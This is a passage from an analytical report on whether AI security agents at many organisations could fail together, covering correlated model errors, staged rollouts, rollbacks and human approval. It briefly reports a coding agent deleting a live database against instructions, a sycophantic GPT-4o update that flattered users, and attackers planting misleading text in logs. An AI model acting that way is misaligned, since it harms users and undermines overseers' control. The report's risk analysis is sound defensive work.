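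Every exception also gives an attacker a safer place to operate. Microsoft lets customers exclude network addresses from automatic attack disruption but advises against it, because the exclusions weaken protection against serious attacks. A hospital might reasonably exclude its patient-records server from automatic isolation and keep an analyst on call to approve isolating it. With nobody on call, the exclusion would still prevent a wrongful shutdown, but the records would have less protection at night.

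## Would agents in different organisations make the same error at the same time?

They could, if they misjudge the same kind of input and many organisations receive it within a short time. Experiments show that language models often share errors, even when different companies built them, but few of these experiments used security alerts. Whether organisations would receive the input at about the same time depends mostly on what triggers the error.

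In July 2024, machines in different organisations crashed at about the same time because every exposed sensor read the same channel file, and named pipes are so common that most machines soon reached the faulty comparison.

Timing can matter as much as the error itself. Suppose agents at 1,000 hospitals each have a 60 per cent chance of mistaking a certain backup job for data theft, and each hospital runs the job once a year. If the jobs fall on random days, the agents make one or two mistakes a day across all the hospitals, and each looks like a local problem. If a software supplier starts the job everywhere on the same night, the same error rate leaves about 600 hospitals with the problem by morning.

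### How often do models share an error?

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. On Helm, a Stanford leaderboard where 71 models answered 14,042 questions, the average pair did so 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent.

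More accurate models agreed on their errors more often, even after the researchers controlled for shared companies and, where they knew it, shared architecture. Customers will buy the most accurate security agents, which make fewer mistakes, but the mistakes that remain may overlap more.

Kim and colleagues also simulated employers that use models to screen applicants, which resembles separate organisations buying separate agents. Each employer interviewed the quarter of applicants that its model ranked highest. With 20 employers, each using a model picked at random, about 20 per cent of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3 per cent if the rankings had been random. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable, so part of the agreement between models may have been correct.

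The figure for forecasting is higher but less reliable. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of each of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. A model's error was its probability minus the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). For each pair of models, the correlation between their errors was between 0.74 and 0.82, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means they rise and fall together exactly.

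Some models may have learned the outcomes in training, since the questions went back to 2019. Spiro flagged 27.1 per cent of the questions as probable leaks because all three models answered them correctly and with extreme confidence. Without those questions, the average correlation rose only from 0.77 to 0.78.

The subtraction is a bigger problem because it puts the same outcome into both errors. If two programs ignored the question and each picked a random probability between 40 and 60 per cent, and half the events happened, their errors would have a correlation of about 0.99 even though the programs shared no reasoning. Spiro's figure is therefore weak evidence that the models were wrong for the same reason, although it does show that they were often wrong in the same direction.

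### Ten agents that count as 1.4

Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*. They asked four small models to choose between a true and a false answer to questions about popular misconceptions, and recorded only whether each choice was wrong. The correlation between errors was 0.68 for separate runs of the same model and 0.40 for runs of different models.

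A correlation like this reduces the value of a second opinion. Suppose *N* agents judge the same case, each agent's error has variance *v*, and every pair of agents has error correlation *r*. The variance of their average error is:

```
(v / N) × (1 + (N - 1) × r)
```

For *M* independent agents it would be *v / M*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent agents:

```
M = N / (1 + (N - 1) × r)
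```

With ten agents and a correlation of 0.68, *M* is 10 / 7.12, or about 1.4. At a correlation of 0.40, it is 2.2. More copies of the same model hardly help, because *M* cannot exceed 1/*r*, which is about 1.5 when *r* is 0.68. Begin and colleagues saw the same limit when they let copies of one model bet against each other in a simulated market. Markets of 5, 10, 20 and 40 agents were right 66 to 70 per cent of the time, no better than a single agent.

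Staff at different organisations share findings informally. If a bank's agent calls a program malicious and an analyst there hears that agents at nine other banks have done the same, the verdict looks almost certain. But if all ten agents run on the same model and receive the same evidence, the other nine verdicts may add little to the first.

The correlation also affects how far a mistake spreads. If two agents each err on a share *p* of cases, the chance that the second errs on a case that the first got wrong is:

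```
p + r × (1 - p)
```

### Does a different provider help?

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies. Each model had to pick the better answer in each of 400 pairs. All three were right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. If two such models are each wrong 8 per cent of the time, the formula above gives a 60 per cent chance that the second repeats an error made by the first.

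The researchers also compared providers directly, using these models and three of Google's Gemini models. Pairs from different providers had an average error correlation of 0.42, and pairs of Gemini models averaged 0.40. A customer who switched from one leading provider to another would therefore have gained almost no independence on this test.

Pairing a leading model with a small open-weight model, which anyone can download, lowered the correlation to 0.07. But the small models were right only about two-thirds of the time, so much of that independence came from extra mistakes. A majority vote of three leading models was right in 93.3 per cent of cases, compared with 91.5 per cent for a vote of all six leading models and five small ones.

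Two studies from November 2026 reached similar results on other tasks. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), different models' errors on rough numerical estimates had a correlation of 0.59, so even 30 estimates from different models would count as only 1.65 independent ones. Models from the same family were not distinguishably more alike in their errors than those from different families. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a Gemma model and a large Qwen model had more similar errors than two Qwen models of different sizes. That comparison involves too few models to establish a general rule.

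A different model is still better than another copy of the same one, as the fall from 0.68 to 0.40 in Begin's experiment suggests. But a buyer can't tell how much better from the vendor's name and would have to measure it. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, propose a test that needs only the models' answers to ordinary prompts. They put two models' answers through a compression program, which saves more space if the texts share patterns, and correct for how often each character occurs. Among 38 models, the least similar pairs on this measure had about half as much correlated failure on ten other benchmarks as the most similar pairs. They have not yet tried the test on agents that use tools.

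### Shared errors or hard questions?

Models can also fail together because some questions are hard. Suppose half the questions are hard, and two models each get 5 per cent of the easy questions and 45 per cent of the hard ones wrong, with independent errors within each group. Each model is wrong on 25 per cent of questions overall. Both are wrong on 10.25 per cent, compared with the 6.25 per cent expected if their errors were independent across all questions. This gives an error correlation of 0.21 without any shared blind spot.

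In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed Kim's data, accounting for each question's estimated difficulty. Much of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs it became slightly negative. Nikhil Garg worked on both papers, so the reanalysis is partly a criticism of his own earlier method.

The second experiment shows why the correction can go too far. With only OpenAI's models in the analysis, the excess agreement almost vanished, although these models probably have a lot in common. The calculation treats a question as hard if most models in the group fail it, so it counts a weakness shared by every model as difficulty. When models from other companies were added, the excess agreement among OpenAI's models reappeared.

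Hossain and colleagues also checked for difficulty, using the small open-weight models to decide which cases were hard. The average correlation between leading models stayed at about 0.47 on one set of cases and fell from 0.42 to 0.38 on another. This makes difficulty a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out, because different cases may be hard for small and large models.

Agents at 200 companies might misjudge the same alert because they share a blind spot or because the alert is hard. Either way, 200 servers go down together. The cause matters when choosing a remedy, because a different model may not have the same blind spot but will probably also struggle with a hard alert, and so may the analyst who has to approve the response.

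### What do studies of alert triage add?

Investigating an intrusion involves much more than picking the better answer in a pair. In *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations*, Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to an investigation. They gave five leading models the logs from 51 scenarios, some with attacks and some without. Several models were good at finding stolen data, but on the other tasks the models often reported harmless activity as an attack. Unusual names and large volumes of activity seemed to trigger these false alarms. A new version of a common program can produce both in every organisation that installs it.

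Agents can also share the opposite mistake of missing real attacks. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues tested five agent designs that ran on the same model in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026), giving them 1,247 alerts. The agents could search the surrounding logs before deciding whether to close an alert or pass it to an analyst. Each design missed at least 40 per cent of the 225 alerts that belonged to an attack. Four of the five designs closed at least 88 per cent of the attack alerts for which their searches found nothing.

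An empty search result may mean that nothing happened, that the agent searched in the wrong place, or that the logs were incomplete. If a faulty data connection dropped the same records at many customers, their agents might all find nothing and wrongly close real alerts. However, the figures come from one simulated attack, and two rules about web-server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts, so the agents may have been repeating much the same mistake.

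Tsegai and colleagues then built a sixth design, in which one agent challenges the proposed verdict and another demands stronger evidence before closing an alert. Using the same model, this design missed only 3.1 per cent of the attack alerts, though it sent more alerts to analysts. Two organisations using the same model can therefore have very different error rates if their vendors build the surrounding software differently.

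Different models can also fail together when they lack the same information. In *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (2026), every model classified the malicious cases as benign when given only the alert and the result of one overview query. With a fuller investigation, GPT-5-mini classified all the malicious cases correctly.

These experiments do not measure how often agents at different organisations would make the same error at the same time. Anand and Tsegai used fixed sets of logs, whereas each customer's agent would read logs from its own network. Researchers could test this by placing the same harmless program update in the logs of ten different networks, running an agent on each, and counting how many classified it as an attack.

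### Why customers' agents might disagree

Local data is probably the best protection against a shared mistake. One hospital's logs may record that an administrator approved a new program that morning, while another's record only that the program appeared. Stored feedback and company-specific instructions also make agents differ. When Begin and colleagues gave ten copies of a model different roles, such as sceptic or subject expert, the correlation between the copies' errors fell from 0.60 to 0.44.

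A language model chooses its words partly at random, which makes agents running the same model a little less likely to make the same error. A setting called temperature controls the amount of randomness. In Begin's tests, raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1.0 lowered the correlation between runs of one model from 0.85 to 0.54 with little loss of accuracy. At 1.5 the correlation was 0.21, but accuracy fell from 71 to 62 per cent. A security vendor is unlikely to accept that many extra mistakes to make its agents' mistakes less alike.

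Differences between customers can limit the harm even when most agents that see an update make the same mistake. Customers may use different model families, or give the same agent different permissions. As an invented example, suppose 1,000 organisations have an agent, and half of them install the same program update on one day. If 60 per cent of the agents that see the update misjudge it, 300 organisations get a wrong verdict. If a fifth of those let the agent isolate machines without approval, 60 have an outage and the other 240 have a bad recommendation waiting for an analyst.

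### What could synchronise them?

These events could present many agents with the same problem within hours:

| Trigger | Who causes it | Likely result | Would a different model help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed model or instructions | the agent's vendor or model provider | agents misread routine activity | yes, if that model has not changed too |
| Faulty intelligence feed | the company that publishes the feed | agents block a harmless address | only if the model questions the feed |
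| Update to a widely installed program | any software company | agents isolate machines that run it | sometimes |
| Provider outage | the company that hosts the model | alerts wait without investigation | yes, if another company hosts it |

A changed model can do harm during routine events. If a new version mistakes nightly backups for data theft, every customer's backups will trigger the error within a day. The errors would occur at night in each time zone, so European companies might be in trouble while American ones were still at work.

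A faulty threat feed can mislead even agents built on different models, because the error is in the evidence they share. If a feed wrongly listed a large cloud service's address as a known attacker's, agents on several models could all reason sensibly from that entry and still block the service. Using different models would offer little protection unless some agents checked the entry against another source.

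A program update could trigger the same error in many organisations without the supplier changing the agent. For example, a browser company might release a version that contacts a new server and rewrites thousands of stored files. CrowdStrike sent the file that triggered its own outage, but this update would come from a company that may not know the agents exist.

During a provider outage, a vendor could switch its customers to a backup model, but they would all start using that model at once. Attackers could also create a common trigger by planting the same misleading text in many organisations' logs.

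One trigger reaches more customers when the market is more concentrated. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that three model providers account for more than 80 per cent of deployments. It advises insurers to exclude losses from a model provider's failure for now, because too many customers could claim at once. Several of its authors work for insurance companies, which have an interest in how people see this risk, but insurers would have less reason to refuse the business if they expected such failures to stay isolated.

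In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) treat a bad update as a shock to every agent on the same model. In their calculations, adding more agents never brings the expected loss in the worst cases below a certain level. They work for the US Federal Reserve system but write in their own name, and they conclude that monitoring cannot remove this risk and that organisations should limit their shared dependence beforehand. Their numbers are illustrative, and the strongest form of the conclusion assumes an irreversible action that no review can intercept, so it applies better to an agent that deletes data than to one that disconnects a server.

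### Has it already happened?

The public record does not establish that language-model security agents have made the same wrong decision at several customers at once. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) lists 487 publicly disclosed events involving AI agents from 2022 to 2026. In 92 of them, an agent or other AI system failed without an attacker, and 87 of those failures caused real harm. In one of the best-known failures in the registry, a coding agent that was not doing security work reportedly deleted a live database on the programming platform Replit in July 2025, despite repeated instructions not to change anything.

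The registry's totals cannot show whether a failure affected more than one customer. Kumar and colleagues merge all reports of the same event into one record, so a mistake at 200 companies would count the same as a mistake at one. The registry also depends on public disclosure. A company whose agent wrongly isolates a server for an hour has little reason to announce it, and without reports from other customers it may never learn that they had the same problem at the same time.

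## Would a staged rollout and a rollback contain an agent's error?

A staged rollout would probably catch an error that an agent makes often and that is easy to recognise. It could miss an error that is rare, looks like a correct decision, or appears only after a later event. Restoring the previous model would still leave staff to sort out the actions agents had already taken.

The Falcon fault was easy to contain in principle because it crashed nearly every host that loaded the file, usually within minutes, and the blue screen was obvious. An agent's error may have none of these properties. It might affect one alert in thousands, because it depends on the contents of the alert and the surrounding logs, and it cannot appear until such an alert arrives. It can also look like a success, as McAfee's mistake did in 2010.

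### How many decisions does a canary need?

One test host reveals a fault that crashes every host. For a rarer error, suppose that an agent gets a share *p* of its decisions wrong, and that each decision is equally likely to be wrong regardless of the others. The chance that a canary of *n* decisions includes at least one error is:

```
1 - (1 - p)^n
```

| Share of decisions that are wrong | Chance that 1,000 decisions include no error | Decisions needed for a 95% chance of at least one |
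|---|---|---|
| all | 0% | 1 |
| 1 in 100 | less than 0.01% | about 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | about 30,000 |

Suppose a vendor has 1,000 customers, each with 500 alerts a day, and tries a new version of its agent on ten of them. The new version makes 5,000 decisions a day, so the vendor needs six days to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a 1-in-10,000 error at least once. That wait is tolerable for a new model but too long for an urgent change to the agent's instructions.

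The formula does not hold if errors cluster. Suppose ten of the 1,000 customers use an unusual backup program, and the agent makes all its mistakes there, on one decision in 100. The error rate across all customers is still 1 in 10,000, but there is a 90 per cent chance that the canary includes none of these ten customers, in which case running it for longer would not reveal the error. If the vendor spread the 30,000 decisions across 300 customers, the chance of missing the error would fall to about 12 per cent.

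An error doesn't prove that the new version is worse, because every agent makes some mistakes. If the old version is wrong once in 10,000 decisions and the new one twice, then in 30,000 decisions the vendor should expect three errors from the old version and six from the new one. But about 15 per cent of the time, the new version would make three or fewer by chance, and would then look no worse than the old one.

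Rare errors also do less harm. In this example, a 1-in-10,000 error that reached every customer would cause 50 wrong decisions a day, most of them affecting a single computer or account. A canary is therefore good at stopping errors that occur often from the start, which would do the most damage at once. But it can miss a rare error that cuts off hundreds of servers with one command, or an error that is rare during the canary stage and becomes common later.

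### Errors that look like correct decisions

A canary helps only if somebody recognises the errors in it. After an agent isolates a laptop, no attack spreads from it whether or not there was an intruder, so the absence of an attack doesn't show that the agent was right. The owner may complain, but owners also complain when their laptops really were infected. If staff recognise only one wrong decision in ten, the vendor needs about 300,000 decisions instead of 30,000, which would take 60 days with the ten-customer canary.

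OpenAI had trouble recognising a fault in an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the rollout began on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By Sunday, staff could see that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the model's standing instructions, to reduce the harm. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

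OpenAI had tried the update on a small number of users first, and they seemed to like it. But users' approval is a poor test for flattery, and the company had also trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably helped make it too agreeable. Some expert testers had thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because the measurements looked good. A security vendor could repeat this mistake by judging a canary on how often analysts accept the agent's verdicts. A version that wrote more persuasive explanations would score well even if it were no more accurate.

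Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes an error that was frequent enough for a canary to encounter but still hard to recognise. From 5 August 2025, the company's systems sent some requests for its Sonnet 4 model to servers configured for much longer texts, which made the answers worse. This affected 0.8 per cent of requests at first, so a random sample of 1,000 would have contained about eight affected requests. Anthropic's evaluations missed the problem, partly because the model often recovers from isolated mistakes. The first complaints from users looked much like the usual variation in feedback, and two more bugs in late August added to the confusion by producing different symptoms.

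On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers sent more requests to the wrong ones. In the worst hour, two days later, the error affected 16 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests. The company deployed a fix on 4 September, 30 days after the error began.

### Stable scores and changing verdicts

An agent may also judge the same case differently each time. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, gave agents built on 15 models two sets of tasks, 165 for a general assistant and 26 in airline customer service. Each agent attempted every task five times. If it succeeded on a share *s* of its attempts at a task, its consistency on that task was:

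```
(2s - 1)^2
```

An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1 for consistency, one that succeeds four times out of five scores 0.36, and one that succeeds three times out of five scores 0.04. Consistency was low for all the models, although the researchers had turned off deliberate randomness wherever the provider allowed it. Small differences in how busy servers do arithmetic can still change an answer. Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy had improved much more than reliability, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The agents handled technical faults well, such as a tool that failed to respond, but many did worse when the researchers reworded the instructions.

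None of these tasks involved security alerts. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026) comes closer. It tested programs that use a language model to look for malicious code or instructions in add-ons for agents, running each program three times on the same add-ons. Overall scores hardly changed between runs, but on one dataset, two of the programs changed their verdicts on 57.4 and 64.3 per cent of the add-ons. A vendor that watched only the overall score in its canary would have thought these programs were stable. All of the language-model tests used Qwen3.6, so other models might do better.

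An error is harder to catch before release if the agent makes it inconsistently. If an agent misjudges a certain backup job one time in five, a single trial will miss the error 80 per cent of the time, and five trials will all miss it 33 per cent of the time. But the same job would not mislead every customer's agent at once.

An agent's verdicts can be consistent and still be poor. In *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts*, a Gemma model that received only the alert and one overview query called every case benign, often without giving a real reason. A canary test that counted only wrongly isolated computers would not have detected this problem.

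### Errors that wait for an event

A staged rollout cannot catch an error before its trigger occurs, as in the Microsoft 365 outage. The Falcon sensor's defect likewise went unnoticed for nearly five months because field 21 held a wildcard.

Google had a similar failure in 2025. On 29 May, it added a feature to Service Control, which checks policies on how much customers may use its cloud services. Google released the code region by region, but the faulty part never ran during the rollout because it needed a particular policy change to trigger it, according to the incident report quoted by the software developer Willison (2025). That change came on 12 June, and customers' requests failed across Google Cloud, including Google's own Security Operations products. Google managed these policies globally, so the regional rollout of the code gave little protection.

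An agent might have an error that appears only on certain dates. Suppose a new version treats repeated times in a log as evidence that an intruder has tampered with it. The vendor releases the version in stages from September, allowing a week for each, and every stage passes. On the last Sunday of October, clocks across Europe go back at the same moment, and logs that use local time repeat an hour. By then every customer has the new version, and agents in thousands of organisations could start isolating healthy servers on the same night.

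In spring 2026, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had a bug triggered by an ordinary event, a user returning to a session after more than an hour. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that Anthropic changed the software on 26 March to discard the model's older reasoning once, when the user returned. Instead, the software kept discarding reasoning at every later step, so the agent carried on working with less and less record of why it had chosen its earlier actions. The change had passed human and automated reviews, automated tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to reproduce, and the company fixed it on 10 April.

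A security agent with the same bug might work perfectly in short tests and fail after waiting an hour for an analyst's approval.

CrowdStrike could close the gap in its tests by trying a specific pattern in each field of every template, because a template has a fixed number of fields. Nobody can list every event that might mislead an agent, but a vendor can replay a year of old logs, which would include the clock change, or keep some customers on the old version for several months so that a dormant error cannot reach everyone.

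### Reverting the model

A hosted model runs on its provider's servers, so the provider can restore an earlier version for everyone without sending a technician to a customer's machine. That is a real advantage over the repair of Falcon's crashed hosts. How long it takes depends mostly on how soon someone recognises the problem:

| Fault | Time from first release or effect to reversal or fix |
|---|---|
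| Google Cloud's policy check, June 2025 | 40 minutes |
| Lower-quality answers from Claude Opus 4.1, August 2025 | 56.5 hours |
| Word limits in Claude Code's instructions, April 2026 | 4 days |
| Sycophantic GPT-4o, April 2025 | about 5 days |
| Discarded reasoning in Claude Code, March 2026 | 15 days |
| Sonnet 4 requests sent to the wrong servers, August 2025 | 30 days |
| Less reasoning by default in Claude Code, March 2026 | 34 days |

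Google's failure produced obvious errors. TechRadar's *We know what caused the recent massive Google Cloud outage* reports that Google's engineers found the cause within ten minutes and finished switching off the faulty part within 40. The figure for Opus 4.1 comes from a notice, quoted by Willison, in which Anthropic attributed the problem to an upgrade to the software that runs the model. In the 34-day case, Anthropic had deliberately made Claude Code reason less so that it would respond faster, and reversed the decision after users complained.

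A rollback usually starts with restoring the old model, but this may not restore the old behaviour. Anthropic adjusts the software around its models for each release. The word limits in the table were meant to make the newer Opus 4.7 less wordy, but in one evaluation they also reduced the performance of Opus 4.6 by 3 per cent. A vendor that went back to an older model but kept the new instructions would give its customers a combination that perhaps nobody had tested.

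The agent's memory can also preserve the mistake after a rollback. If the faulty version saved a note wrongly saying that a backup server is compromised, the restored model may read it and isolate the server again. Tsegai and colleagues cite research in which an early error spread through information shared by several agents, although that research concerned general reasoning tasks.

A rollback may not undo an agent's error, because other software may already have acted on the agent's verdict, for instance by copying a blocked address to every firewall in the company. *Risk Architecture for AI-Native Engineering Teams* (Iyer, 2026) therefore recommends deciding beforehand who has the authority to correct those systems after a rollback. It also warns that a customer may be unable to restore an agent's behaviour if an outside provider has changed the model. These conclusions come from invented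 scenarios and a review of public incidents, so they identify plausible gaps but do not show how common those gaps are.

### Reversing what agents have done

*Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes an agent's internal state from the state of the world. Software can always cut an agent's context back to an earlier point, but it can only partly undo the agent's actions in the world, and how much it can undo depends on the action.

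| Agent's mistake | How to reverse it | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated a healthy computer | lift the isolation | work the computer missed while offline |
| Disabled a legitimate account | enable it again | failed jobs and incomplete orders |
| Deleted data | restore a backup, if there is one | changes made since the backup |
| Closed an alert about a real attack | reopen the alert | whatever the intruder did in the meantime |

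Lifting an isolation takes one command, but lifting every isolation that a faulty version ordered could reconnect infected computers. Suppose the agents isolated 1,000 computers, of which 700 really were infected. Lifting every isolation would put those 700 back on their networks. If staff spent ten minutes checking each computer first, the work would take about 167 hours. Customers would again face a long queue of repairs, even though every computer still starts.

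Good records could shorten this queue. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) proposes linking each outside action to the stored information that justified it. If a threat feed turned out to contain a false address, the vendor could find the actions based on that address and leave the rest alone. But only 27 of the 435 works in the survey offer any way to roll something back.

Another method, borrowed from databases, is to break a long operation into steps and prepare a reversing step for each. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) applies this to agents and requires explicit permission for any action that has no reversing step. For example, an agent could save an account's permissions before disabling it. The method is harder to use when several agents work at once. If a second agent has meanwhile moved the servers to a new account, restoring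 the old one may leave two accounts with the same permissions.

A quick rollback does not protect against irreversible actions, such as deleting the only copy of a file. Nagaraj and Lee's case for prevention applies here. An organisation could, for instance, deny its agents permission to delete data.

### Human approval as a brake

Agents could still be safer than Falcon was in July 2024. The sensor evaluated its new rule without human approval, while an organisation can require an analyst's approval before an agent isolates a machine. An agent that investigates each alert also spreads its mistakes over hours or days, which leaves time to stop it, and most of its commands can be undone with another command. Tsegai and colleagues point out that a language model can explain its verdict, so an analyst can examine the evidence and overrule it. Rabanser and colleagues credit human review with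 making AI coding assistants widely useful despite their imperfect reliability.

Kumar and colleagues report figures that seem to support this, but they warn against reading the pattern as an effect of autonomy. Their incident registry has 336 records in which a generative AI system acted. Of the records involving agents that needed approval, 8 per cent describe real harm, compared with 54 per cent for fully autonomous agents. However, almost all the records in the approval group are research demonstrations or vulnerability reports, which seldom involve real harm, and only two describe an actual attack or a failure without an attacker.

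Approval works best when requests arrive one at a time. Suppose an agent misreads a routine software update and asks to isolate 300 computers in one company. An analyst who spends five minutes on each request would need 25 hours to review them all. By CrowdStrike's figures, an intruder takes 29 minutes on average to reach a second machine, which is enough time for the analyst to review only five requests. If the requests look alike, it is tempting to approve them all together, and one mistaken click would then isolate all 300 computers.

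The same 300 requests would be easier to handle if they were spread over 300 organisations, each with its own analyst. If nine in ten analysts caught the mistake, about 30 organisations would have a wrongly isolated computer. But the analysts would all read explanations from the same model, so they might be misled together. Many organisations also pay an outside company to run their security, so the requests could still end up with one team.

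An organisation also has to decide what its agent does when nobody answers a request for approval. Waiting gives a real intruder more time. If the agent goes ahead after ten minutes, the analyst with 300 requests will have reviewed two of them, and the other 298 actions will go ahead unreviewed.
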